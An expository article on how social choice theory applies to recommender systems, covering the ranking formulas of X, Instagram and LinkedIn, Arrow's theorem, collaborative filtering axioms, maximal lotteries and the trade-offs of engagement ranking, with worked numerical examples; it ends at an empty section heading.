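# Social choice problems in recommender systems and other narrow AI

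## Why a personal feed is also a collective choice

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, products or job openings, for each of its users. Recommenders order the posts on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, and suggest songs, films and purchases on many other services. Social choice theory, a field shared by economics and philosophy, studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Its usual examples are elections and committees, but it also applies to recommenders, because one system serves many people who want different things. Readers differ in taste, creators (anyone who supplies the items, from musicians to sellers) all want attention, and the company that runs the system has its own aims. Similar conflicts arise in other narrow AI systems, which perform one kind of task, such as matching donated kidneys to patients or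 surplus food to food banks.

### How a recommender ranks

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the design that most large recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough search narrows the remaining pool, which can run to billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A model then predicts how likely the user is to click, reply to, share or keep watching each one. These measured responses are called engagement. A formula combines the predictions into one score per candidate, often along with other signals such as the credibility of the source, and the system sorts the candidates by score. Many systems then adjust the top of the list, for instance to break up a run of posts on one topic.

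X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code in March 2023, and Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, traced a request through it. The system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts that the user follows. A neural network estimates the probability of each kind of response, and the score is a weighted sum:

score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like) + …

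Here is an example with two invented posts, scored on only these three terms. For a given user, post A has a 2% chance of a reply, 5% of a repost and 30% of a like, so it scores 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.47. Post B has a 4% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 5% of a like, so it scores 0.54 + 0.01 + 0.025 = 0.575. Post B ranks higher, although the user is six times as likely to press "like" on post A.

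Other companies' formulas look similar. Instagram's feed scores a few hundred candidates per request with a weighted sum of predictions, according to *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), by Chen, Wang and colleagues at Meta, Instagram's owner. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), by Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, explains that LinkedIn's feed also weights predicted actions, including lingering on a post past a set time, liking, commenting and sharing.

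### Users, creators and the platform

Researchers long judged recommenders only by whether the user liked the results. In *Beyond Personalization*, Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019) name three parties that can benefit. Users get items that fit their needs without searching for them. Creators get a chance of a sale, a listener or a reader each time the system shows their work. The platform benefits from bringing the two together, for example by earning a commission on each sale.

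They also give a formal test for whether a system serves the user alone. A recommender is a function that takes a user, an item and the record of past behaviour and returns a score. If it serves only the user, then whenever the user rates item *i* at least as high as item *j*, the function must score *i* at least as high as *j*. A shop that raises the scores of high-margin products breaks this condition, and so does a music service that raises the scores of unknown artists out of fairness to them. The score then combines several parties' interests, and someone has to decide how much weight each gets.

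This line of research has been called multistakeholder recommendation since 2017, and the list of parties it considers has grown since then. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, use music streaming as an example. Listeners want enjoyment, labels and artists want income and exposure, and the service wants revenue and loyal customers. Songwriters earn royalties when other people perform their songs, and concert venues depend on which acts find an audience. These goals can conflict. For example, a service that favours popular songs to raise its income makes artists who are still trying to build a following less visible.

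Meta says that Facebook's feed ranking uses, among other predictions, how likely a user's reaction to a page's post is to encourage the page's owner to share more. The order in which a reader sees posts therefore depends partly on what motivates creators, though Meta's stated reason is the value of those future posts to the reader.

### One film for three people

The collective problem is easiest to see when everyone must share a single item. A group recommender is software that picks a film, restaurant or playlist for a group. *Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Burke and Abdollahpouri, 2017) leaves group recommenders out of its classification because all the members are on the same side of the transaction and receive the same recommendation. This makes group recommenders a useful first example, since we can set aside the interests of creators and the platform.

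Suppose three friends rate two films out of ten, and two systems that each have all the ratings choose a film for the group. Film X gets 9, 9 and 1, and film Y gets 6, 6 and 6. The first system compares the averages, 6.33 and 6, and plays X, which one friend hates. The second protects the least satisfied person by comparing the lowest ratings, 1 and 6, so it plays Y, and two friends miss a film they would have loved.

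Social choice theory has terms for the parts of this problem. A *preference ranking* is a person's ordering of the options. The third friend, for example, ranks Y above X. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for someone. Utilities hold more information than a ranking because they include the size of the gap between options, as with the first friend's 9 and 6, as well as the order. An *aggregation rule* is any procedure that turns many people's preferences or ratings into one ranking or choice. Examples include taking the average and majority vote, which X wins by two to one.

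A *social welfare function* is a formula that scores an outcome from the utilities of everyone affected. The utilitarian sum adds them up and gives X 19 and Y 18. Maximin looks only at the worst-off person and gives X 1 and Y 6. (Some textbooks, among them Stanford's *Aggregation*, use the term differently, for a rule that takes in everyone's rankings and returns a ranking for society.)

An *interpersonal comparison* is a claim that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss. Switching from Y to X gives two friends three points each and takes five from the third. The utilitarian sum counts this as a net gain of one point, which assumes that a point is worth the same to all three. If the third friend gives out low marks freely, the real loss may be smaller than it looks. Rules that use only rankings avoid the comparison, but by Arrow's theorem, no such rule can meet a short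 list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more options.

People who judge group choices from outside do not settle on one rule either. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) showed 284 participants invented groups of five, with each member's ratings of ten restaurants and the restaurant recommended to the group. Each participant saw four groups: one where all members had similar tastes, one where all differed, one with a lone dissenter, and one split into two camps. Participants rated, from −3 to 3, whether the recommendation was fair to all, whether the members would be satisfied and whether they would agree on it. Six conditions each used a single rule for all four groups. In a seventh, a language model trained on earlier human judgements of this kind chose one of the six rules for each group.

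| Rule | Ranks restaurants by | Fairness | Satisfaction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | total of all ratings | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Taking turns | members' picks, one after another | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Least misery | the lowest rating any member gave | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Approval | number of ratings above a threshold | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | support in the majority of ratings | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
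| Most pleasure | the highest rating any member gave | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Model's choice | whichever of the six it picked | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Averaged over all groups, the seven conditions did not differ significantly on fairness (p = .068), but the effect of a rule depended on the group (p < .001 on all three questions). In groups with two camps, the sum and approval voting scored significantly below the model's choice on fairness and agreement. In groups with a lone dissenter, majority scored below the model's choice on satisfaction and agreement. The model chose "most pleasure" only for groups with similar tastes, and it chose four different rules for the four two-camp groups. This fits the observation in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) that uniform groups are simple, while it is hard to find anything that suits a divided group.

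The participants were outsiders judging fictitious diners, and the study included only four groups of each make-up. The model scored slightly higher than plain turn-taking on fairness and agreement, and no higher on satisfaction. The study gives stronger evidence that the right rule depends on who disagrees with whom than it gives for any overall ranking of rules.

### Why separate feeds do not remove the conflict

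One person's feed is connected to everyone else's in four ways, even when the items never run out. Personalization does remove some of the need to aggregate preferences, since the three friends can go home and each watch a different film. Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out that recommending a hit song to one listener leaves it just as available and attractive to the next, whereas in a job recommender, sending a second applicant to the same opening can hurt the first one's chances.

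**Other users' behaviour goes into each prediction.** *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) describes a simple system that finds users whose past likes resemble yours and ranks posts by how many of those users liked them. This is a vote among users chosen by the software. In commercial systems, the vote is less explicit. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, Instagram uses how often other people scrolled past a post to predict whether someone will scroll past it. At LinkedIn, Hertel and colleagues found that a member's own history could not replace data on a post's general popularity, and that popularity was a key signal for members with little history. They also update the model daily on data that comes mostly from very active members, though they have seen no sign so far that this harms predictions for less active members.

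Other people's likes may be good evidence of what you will like, so pooling data does not by itself create conflict between users. But when a system has little evidence about a person, that person's feed depends on the habits of users in general, and newcomers with unusual tastes are most at risk of getting poor recommendations.

**Attention is limited.** Meta says that most people have more posts waiting in their Facebook feed than they could browse in one session. If a thousand users each read ten posts, there are ten thousand places to hand out, and a place given to one creator can't go to another. Stray and colleagues contrast this with serving users, where the system can often do better for some without doing worse for others. They add that a small difference in relevance can lead to a large difference in attention, because an item ranked slightly lower can get far less of it. People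 disagree about whether creators are owed a fair share of this exposure, but any ranking divides it among them in some way.

**The same formula ranks posts for every user.** Li and Gao distinguish between estimating how likely a user is to reply, which is a forecast that can be right or wrong, and deciding that a reply is worth 27 likes, which is a judgement the platform makes. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. With that change alone, post A above scores 0.30 and post B scores 0.235, so their order flips even though the user's tastes have not changed.

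Meta says that the influence of each prediction on Facebook varies from person to person, so for someone who never uses the "like" button, time spent reading may be the more useful signal. But the company designs the procedure that varies this influence, and it has to judge that procedure by some overall standard. Instagram's engineers tune their weights against a few main metrics. If such a metric is a total or an average over users, a change that pleases many people and annoys a few counts as an improvement, which is the film problem at a much larger scale.

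This also involves comparing preferences between people, and it is doubtful that the units are the same for each person. Chen and colleagues found that Instagram's prediction of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past rate of liking (1 would mean identical rankings). Much of the prediction therefore reflects how freely a person gives likes rather than how good the post is.

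**Feeds affect people other than the reader.** Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and ran it in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement on posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4% on posts linking to high-credibility ones. The algorithm scores each post with a weighted sum of predicted engagement, so likes and reposts can make up for missing replies. Low-credibility posts therefore get more exposure than they would if the formula required some replies or quotations. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure and sometimes widened it. Holding back posts whose predicted replies and quotations fell below a threshold narrowed it without reducing engagement. Although this was not a live test, it suggests that a choice about scoring can change what circulates during an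 election, which also matters to voters who have never used X.

Users often care about what others see. Stanford's textbook calls such preferences "nosy" and gives the example of not wanting other people to see instructions for building a bomb. Nobody can satisfy that preference by adjusting their own feed. Legislators are also concerned with effects on society. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which was still a proposal when Stray and colleagues described it, has since been adopted. It requires the largest platforms to assess each year the risks their services pose to civic discourse and elections, and it lists changes to the recommender as a possible remedy.

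## What impossibility theorems show about recommender systems

Social choice theory is best known for its impossibility theorems, each of which proves that no rule for combining people's preferences can meet a particular set of conditions, even though each condition looks reasonable alone. Most of these theorems concern elections, but applied to recommender systems, they show what a designer has to give up to combine many users' preferences.

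### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three voters rank three films:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every film loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting gives no ranking. This is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet's paradox, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied voting in eighteenth-century France. If one film beats every other film one-on-one, it is called the Condorcet winner.

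The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. With two or more voters and three or more options, no rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B, not on where anyone puts C.
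- **No dictator:** there is no single voter whose preferences the group always follows.

Majority voting satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that any rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions will sometimes produce a cycle through every available option, so the result gives no information about which option is best.

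The Borda count avoids cycles but violates independence. With three options, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. Suppose three voters rank the films A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Film A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. If the cinema withdraws C, A beats B by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

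Weakening the unanimity requirement alone does not avoid dictatorship. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) scores rules from 0 to 1 on independence and on unanimity. It proves that, when all rankings are possible, any rule with a perfect score on independence and a score above zero on unanimity must have a dictator.

### Predicting one user's ratings from everyone else's

Collaborative filtering predicts what one user will like from other users' ratings. In *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems* (2000), Pennock, Horvitz and Giles treat it as a form of voting. They start with a table of ratings that has a row for each user and a column for each title. The "active user" has rated some titles, and the system must fill in the rest of that user's row. The other users act as the voters, the unseen titles as the candidates, and the predicted order as the election result.

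"Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems" (2000) compares existing methods against four conditions. GroupLens and Ringo, two systems from the mid-1990s, predict a user's rating by averaging other users' ratings, giving more weight to those with similar tastes. A 1999 method by Cohen, Schapire and Singer merges rankings and ignores the size of the ratings.

| Condition | What it requires | Method that can break it |
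|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | a prediction for every table of ratings, covering any title that someone has rated | none known to Pennock and colleagues |
| Unanimity | if all other users rate one unseen title above another, so does the prediction | methods that use correlation, such as GroupLens |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | the predicted order of two unseen titles depends only on ratings of those two and of titles the active user has seen | Cohen, Schapire and Singer |
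| Scale invariance | the predicted order stays the same if any user's ratings are all multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant | GroupLens and Ringo |

Independence lets the system use the seen titles because they show which users are similar to the active user. Scale invariance reflects the common view among economists that one person's marks can't be compared with another's. It is also useful in practice when one critic marks out of 100 and another gives up to five stars.

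The first stage of Cohen, Schapire and Singer's method meets all four conditions but, like majority voting, can produce a cycle. The second stage finds the cycle-free order closest to that result, but this lets other titles affect the order of two films.

Pennock and colleagues conclude that when there are more than two unseen titles, the only methods that meet all four conditions pick one other user and copy that user's preferences. The proof holds the ratings of the seen titles fixed, which leaves a rule that turns other users' ratings of the unseen titles into an order. This is Arrow's problem with numbers in place of rankings. Scale invariance removes any information about whether one user feels more strongly than another, and economists had already extended Arrow's theorem to such ratings, so the rule must have a dictator. The ratings of the seen titles can determine which user is the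 dictator, and if the dictator has not rated a title, a second user decides for that title, and so on.

A dictator does less harm in a recommender system than in an election, because the system can assign each user a different dictator with similar taste. The main drawback is that it makes no use of everyone else's opinions. Unanimity is also easier to question for predictions than for votes. If a user reliably dislikes what everyone else likes, reversing the others' ranking may give the best prediction.

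### Making ratings comparable

One way to avoid the impossibility results is to assume that people's ratings are at least partly comparable. Suppose a system averages the ratings of two users, Ana and Ben. Ana rates films A and B at 9 and 5, and Ben rates them at 4 and 6. The averages are 6.5 for A and 5.5 for B, so A wins. If Ben uses more of the scale and expresses the same preferences as 2 and 8, the averages become 5.5 and 6.5 and B wins, so averaging violates scale invariance.

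Pennock and colleagues replace scale invariance with a weaker condition, *translation invariance*. The predicted order must stay the same if all of any user's ratings shift by a constant, or if everyone's ratings are multiplied by the same positive number. If Ben gave 5 and 7 instead of 4 and 6, A would still win by one point. But the system may now treat Ana's four-point gap as twice Ben's two-point gap.

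With this change, weighted averages are the only methods that meet all four conditions. (Copying one user still counts, as an average with all the weight on one person.) In outline, the reason is as follows. For any two unseen titles, list how much higher each user rates one than the other. By independence and translation invariance, the predicted order can depend only on this list of differences. If title *j* beats *k* with one list, and *k* beats *l* with another, then *j* must beat *l*, and the list for *j* and *l* is the sum of the other two. So adding two winning lists gives another winning list, and so does multiplying one by a positive number. The boundary between winning and losing lists must then be flat, which means it has the form

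w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ = 0,

where each *d* is one user's difference and each *w* is that user's weight. Unanimity rules out negative weights. With Ana's and Ben's original ratings, the sum is ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1. After Ben's stretch it is ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1.

Assuming that differences are comparable gives people who spread their ratings widely more influence than people who bunch them together.

A designer could instead rescale each user's ratings so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. But then the ratings of a third film can determine whether A or B wins. If Ana gives film C a 5 and Ben gives it a 10, A averages 0.5 after rescaling and B averages 0.17, so A wins. If Ana gives C a 1 and Ben gives it a 5, A still averages 0.5, but B averages 0.75 and wins.

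The system can avoid this by measuring each user's range only on titles the active user has seen. When the ratings are complete and everyone has used at least two different ratings on those titles, this method averages many users and still meets all four conditions as worded. The result about copying one user therefore requires a stricter reading of scale invariance, in which people may change their scale only for titles the active user has not seen.

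Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2020), in *Tailored recommendations*, also use the seen titles to put users on a common scale, but start from two other axioms. Under the *Acceptance principle*, the recommended order must keep every preference the active user has expressed. Under the *Pareto principle*, it must rank one title above another if all the other users prefer the first to the second. Treating ratings as utilities, they prove that the only recommendations meeting both axioms are those based on "virtual guides". A virtual guide is a combination of the other users' ratings, with no negative weights, that matches the active user's ratings exactly on the titles that user has rated.

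In their example, the active user has rated three of five titles:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active user | 3 | 4 | 6 | – | – |
| User 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| User 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Virtual guide | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Standard collaborative filtering | – | – | – | 3.33 | 6.33 |

The only virtual guide is half of user 1's ratings plus half of user 2's. If user 2 had spread the same preferences over twice the range, that user's weight would halve and the predictions would stay the same. Standard collaborative filtering finds no correlation between the active user and user 2, so it relies on user 1 alone. It predicts a rating of 6.33 for e and so ranks e above c, which the active user rated 6, although both other users prefer c to e.

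The method gives up universal domain. If the active user prefers a to b and everyone else prefers b to a, the two axioms conflict and no virtual guide exists. When ratings are sparse, many guides often fit. The system can then either choose one or recommend only what they all agree on, which leaves some titles unranked.

### Recommendations through people you trust

Arrow's theorem requires at least three options. Andersen, Borgs and colleagues (2008), in *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems*, prove an impossibility for a single item that people either like or dislike. In their model, people name others whose opinions they trust. Some people have already voted + or −, and the system recommends +, − or 0 (neutral) to everyone else. They propose five axioms:

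- **Symmetry:** people's names do not matter, and the system treats + and − alike.
- **Positive response:** if someone's recommendation is 0 and they add a trusted contact who votes +, it becomes +.
- **Independence of irrelevant stuff:** a recommendation ignores people whom the user cannot reach through a chain of trust. It also ignores whom the voters trust, since they already have their own opinions.
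- **Neighbourhood consensus:** if everyone whom a non-voter trusts votes +, treating that non-voter as a + voter changes nobody else's recommendation.
- **Transitivity:** say that a user trusts group X more than group Y if the user gets a + when X votes + and Y votes −. If a user trusts X more than Y and Y more than Z, the user must trust X more than Z.

Transitivity and neighbourhood consensus conflict in a small network. Carla trusts four people in group X, three in group Y and two in group Z. Each of the three people in Y trusts one further member of Z, whom nobody else trusts. If X votes + and Y votes −, Carla has four + votes against three − votes and gets a +. If Y votes + and Z votes −, she has three + votes against two − votes and gets a +. By transitivity, Carla should trust X more than Z. But when X votes + and Z votes −, the three people in Y have not voted and trust only people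 who voted −. By neighbourhood consensus they count as − votes, so Carla has four + votes against five − votes and gets a −.

Any four of the axioms are compatible. For example, a system that counts only the votes of direct contacts violates neighbourhood consensus but satisfies the other four. Dropping transitivity instead allows a system based on a random walk. The walk starts at the user and follows trust links at random until it reaches someone who has voted, and the system recommends the vote that the walk is more likely to reach. In Carla's network the walk ends at a + with probability 4/9 and at a − with probability 5/9, so the system recommends −. Andersen and colleagues prove that this is the only system that satisfies the other four axioms and two further ones about how trust passes along links. Transitivity seems the easiest of the five to give up, because users want advice about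 an item and don't much need a consistent ranking of the groups they trust.

### When preferences follow a pattern

Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to drop universal domain, because a rule may work well on the preferences people actually have. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie along a line and each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite point. The volume of music in a room is a typical example. Majority voting produces no cycles when preferences are single-peaked. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which applies social choice theory to benchmark rankings, describes a more general condition of this kind that Amartya Sen published in 1966.

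Film ratings are rarely single-peaked, but cycles are rare anyway. In *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith built elections from about 100 million Netflix ratings. Each election was a set of three or four films that at least 350 people had rated without ties. This gave about 14 million three-film elections and 11 million four-film elections. Fewer than 0.05% of the three-film elections were single-peaked. At most 0.11% of the four-film elections in any of their ten samples had a cycle through all four films.

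Mattei and colleagues note that requiring voters to rate every film differently may have made clear winners more common. Full cycles made up a small percentage of cases, but the catalogue was large enough that each sample still contained between 198 and 1,110 of them. Judging by these data, a designer can usually rank a handful of films by majority preference but needs a fallback for the occasional cycle.

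### Choosing by lottery

A rule can also use chance. Arrow's theorem covers only deterministic rules, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) note in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. The mathematician Peter Fishburn studied a rule called *maximal lotteries* in 1984. It gives each option a probability such that no single option would beat a random draw from the lottery, on average, in a majority vote. Formally, let m(i, j) be the share of voters who prefer option *i* to *j* minus the share who prefer *j* to *i*. The probabilities p form a maximal lottery if, for every option *i*,

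p₁m(i, 1) + p₂m(i, 2) + … + pₖm(i, k) ≤ 0.

Maximal lotteries give a Condorcet winner probability 1 if there is one. In the three-film cycle, each film gets 1/3. Maximal lotteries satisfy versions of independence and unanimity adapted to probabilities, and adding a copy of one option does not change the chances of the others. The drawback is that two identical requests can get different answers. This matters less for a feed, which serves the same person many times, than for a one-off decision.

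Computing a maximal lottery normally requires everyone's preferences. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, found a way to approach one by asking people to compare two options at a time. It uses an urn full of balls, each labelled with an option:

1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls and says which option is better. That option wins the round.
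2. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winner's label and puts both balls back.
3. Occasionally, a randomly drawn ball gets a random label instead, so that no option disappears for good.

They prove that with enough balls, the share of rounds each option wins settles close to a maximal lottery, and the rarer the random relabelling, the closer it gets. In the three-film cycle, a surplus of A balls helps C, which beats A, so no film can take over the urn permanently. Voters can join, leave or change their minds while the process runs. But the process may need a very large urn or many rounds, and in the meantime it can pick an option that everyone likes less than some other one.

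*Adaptive Preference Aggregation for Recommender Systems* (Heymann, 2025) adapts the urn process to personalised recommendations. A recommender represents each user only by a profile, a list of numbers that summarises their data, and people with different tastes can have the same profile. The system is meant to find a maximal lottery for each profile. A neural network maps each profile to a number of balls for each item. The system draws two items in proportion to these numbers, and the user picks one. Training then nudges the network towards one more ball for the chosen item and one fewer for the other, with occasional random changes as in the original process.

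Heymann compares this with Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a popular method that learns one score per item for each profile. Scores always form a ranking, so they cannot represent a majority cycle. In a toy experiment where the system could distinguish only two groups of voters, the network recovered the correct lottery for both. This shows only that a neural network can replace the urn in a simple case, since Heymann did not test the method at scale. The method also makes little use of the main idea of collaborative filtering, that some of a person's tastes are evidence about the rest.

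### Pooled training as a voting rule

Most learned recommenders do not use an explicit voting rule, but training one model on many people's judgements amounts to using one. A common method learns from comparisons. It assigns each item *a* a score u(a) and assumes that people choose *a* over *b* with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Training adjusts the scores to fit the observed choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the case where the choices come from people with different preferences and the data don't show who made which choice. They proved that the model then ranks items by Borda count, which here means an item's average share of wins against the other items. This happens because each item's predicted win rate matches its actual one at the best fit, and a higher predicted win rate requires a higher score.

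Among the five voters in the Borda example, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The trained model therefore ranks B first, although most of the voters prefer A to B. **Such models violate independence of irrelevant alternatives**, because the order of A and B depends on C. Personalization reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the same argument applies within each group of users that the model cannot distinguish.

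In practice, the Borda count and majority preference usually agree. When Mattei and colleagues' Netflix elections had a Condorcet winner, the Borda count chose it about 95% of the time. But the match between training and the Borda count assumes that every pair of items is equally likely to be compared. According to Stanford's textbook, oversampling some items changes the implicit voting rule. A recommender's comparisons come from items it chose to show, so its past rankings affect that rule.

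A model trained on numerical ratings uses a different rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that standard regression learns the average rating, so it gives up scale invariance. Their example is an assistant for college applicants that could mention a US grant for low-income students. Suppose, with invented ratings, that 80% of users are well-off and rate information about the grant 4 and other content 5, while the other 20% rate them 10 and 2. The grant information has the higher average, 5.2 against 4.4, but loses 80% of comparisons, so a model trained on ratings would show it and one trained on comparisons would not. More comparisons would not help, because they do not record how much each person cares. The Borda count can also reward people for misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every non-dictatorial rule for choosing one winner from three or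 more possible winners has this problem.

These results assume that the model can give each item any score. Real models compute scores from an item's features, which can make them violate unanimity as well. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that when the score is a weighted sum of features, standard training can rank one item above another even though everyone prefers the second. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extended the result to more flexible formulas and to small neural networks. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that the model cannot fit every comparison, and that training penalizes mistakes most on comparisons that are common or involve very different items. The model may therefore rank two nearly identical items in the wrong order, even when everyone agrees which is better.

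This research is mainly about training language models, but the mathematics applies to any system that scores items in the same way. The proofs use specially constructed cases, so they show that such failures can occur but not how often. Researchers have found partial remedies. Ge and colleagues designed a rule for weighted-sum models that always respects unanimity, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a training algorithm that violates unanimity less often than the standard one. Hollender and Kraiczy keep standard training but change the data. They prove that, under some further assumptions, weighted-sum models respect unanimity if the comparisons evenly cover all kinds of difference between items.

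## The case for maximising total value

The simplest rule for a designer who accepts interpersonal comparisons is to maximise total utility. Most large platforms do something like this when they show each user the items with the highest predicted engagement. Researchers at Google have proposed a more ambitious version, in which the designer defines a social welfare function for users and creators and optimises it over the long run.

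### Ranking by predicted engagement

The argument for engagement ranking relies on revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they do. In every session, the app records what a user opens, skips, watches and replies to, with no extra effort from the user. The record also reflects real choices, since a user who watches one video gives up time they could have spent on another.

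Asking people is harder. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) notes that questions take time and can feel intrusive, that people often misstate their preferences even in simple settings, and that no user could rate a whole catalogue. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with specialists from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items. Such surveys reach only a small fraction of users, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and real answers. Surveys do have an advantage over clicks, because the most active users produce most of the clicks but do not dominate a random sample.

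The best evidence for engagement ranking comes from experiments that gave some users a feed sorted mainly by date. In one Facebook test, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In 2020, similar feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Platforms at the workshop said that people with such feeds also came back less often, and that the effect lasted for months or years. Returning to an app is a more deliberate choice than lingering on a post, so return visits are better evidence of value than time spent is. However, the normal feeds in these tests also used quality signals and other adjustments, so the results do not isolate the effect of predicted engagement.

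Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the reasoning behind engagement ranking in February 2026, at a trial over whether Instagram and YouTube had addicted a young user. According to the Daily Journal, he called time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*, report that the opposing lawyer asked whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive, and that Zuckerberg said he did not think this applied. But heavy use can have causes other than value, and Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X's feed wrongly counts outrage as interest.

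Defenders can answer part of this objection by using more signals. In notes on its ranking code, X (2026) lists fifteen actions that its model predicts for each post, including blocking, muting and reporting, which lower the post's score. In 2012, YouTube stopped optimising for clicks alone and added viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but Cunningham and colleagues report that more users kept coming back in the long run.

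Engagement ranking would also avoid the hardest part of social choice, weighing one user's gain against another's loss, if the score measured how good a post is for a user and one user's feed had no effect on anyone else. Giving each user their highest-scoring posts would then make all users as well off as possible at the same time, so these feeds would be best by both the utilitarian sum and maximin. But feeds do affect other users, partly because they determine which creators stay.

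### When a creator leaves

Boutilier and colleagues give an example with eight users and two creators, P1 and P2. Each user asks for one recommendation per period, and a creator who attracts fewer than four users in a period leaves the platform. Here is a version with invented utilities:

| | Utility from P1 | Utility from P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four users | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| User u | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Three users | 0.2 | 1.0 |

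If the system matches everyone with their favourite, the total is 4 × 1.0 + 0.6 + 3 × 1.0 = 7.6. But P2 then leaves because it has only three users. From then on everyone gets P1, and the total is 4 × 1.0 + 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 5.2 per period.

If the system instead sends u to P2 from the start, both creators have four users and stay, and the total is 4 × 1.0 + 0.5 + 3 × 1.0 = 7.5 in every period. User u loses 0.1 per period, while the three users who prefer P2 each avoid a loss of 0.8. This plan's total is slightly lower after one period but much higher after two, at 15.0 compared with 12.8.

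A platform could easily miss this. Cunningham and colleagues say that companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and P2 might take longer than that to give up. Longer tests can give different results. When Facebook removed some quality signals from the feeds of a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. Even a long test can miss the loss of a creator, because if P2 leaves, users in both arms of the experiment lose P2. The experiments with date-ordered feeds have a similar limitation, since they measured effects on viewers, not creators.

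Boutilier and colleagues therefore propose treating recommendation as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules for people who have their own interests and private information. The designer chooses a social welfare function, then looks for the ranking policy that scores highest on it over time, allowing for how users and creators will respond. Boutilier and colleagues think this would force companies to state which trade-offs they accept. They are not committed to the utilitarian sum, and *Recommender Ecosystems* (2024), a shorter version of their paper, uses it "only for illustration". The function could also give extra weight to the worst-off user or penalise effects on society such as political fragmentation.

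Including creators in the total requires deciding how to measure their utility. If a creator's utility is the number of users they reach, the two creators' total is eight whether or not P2 stays, and P1 is better off alone. If extra users matter less to a creator who already has many, the total is higher when both stay.

The platform could also raise total value by sharing information. A creator with a small audience often cannot tell whether few people want this kind of work, the work is not good enough, or too many others offer the same thing. The platform has data that can distinguish these cases, though sharing it could expose users' private information or competitors' plans.

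### Calculating the best long-run plan

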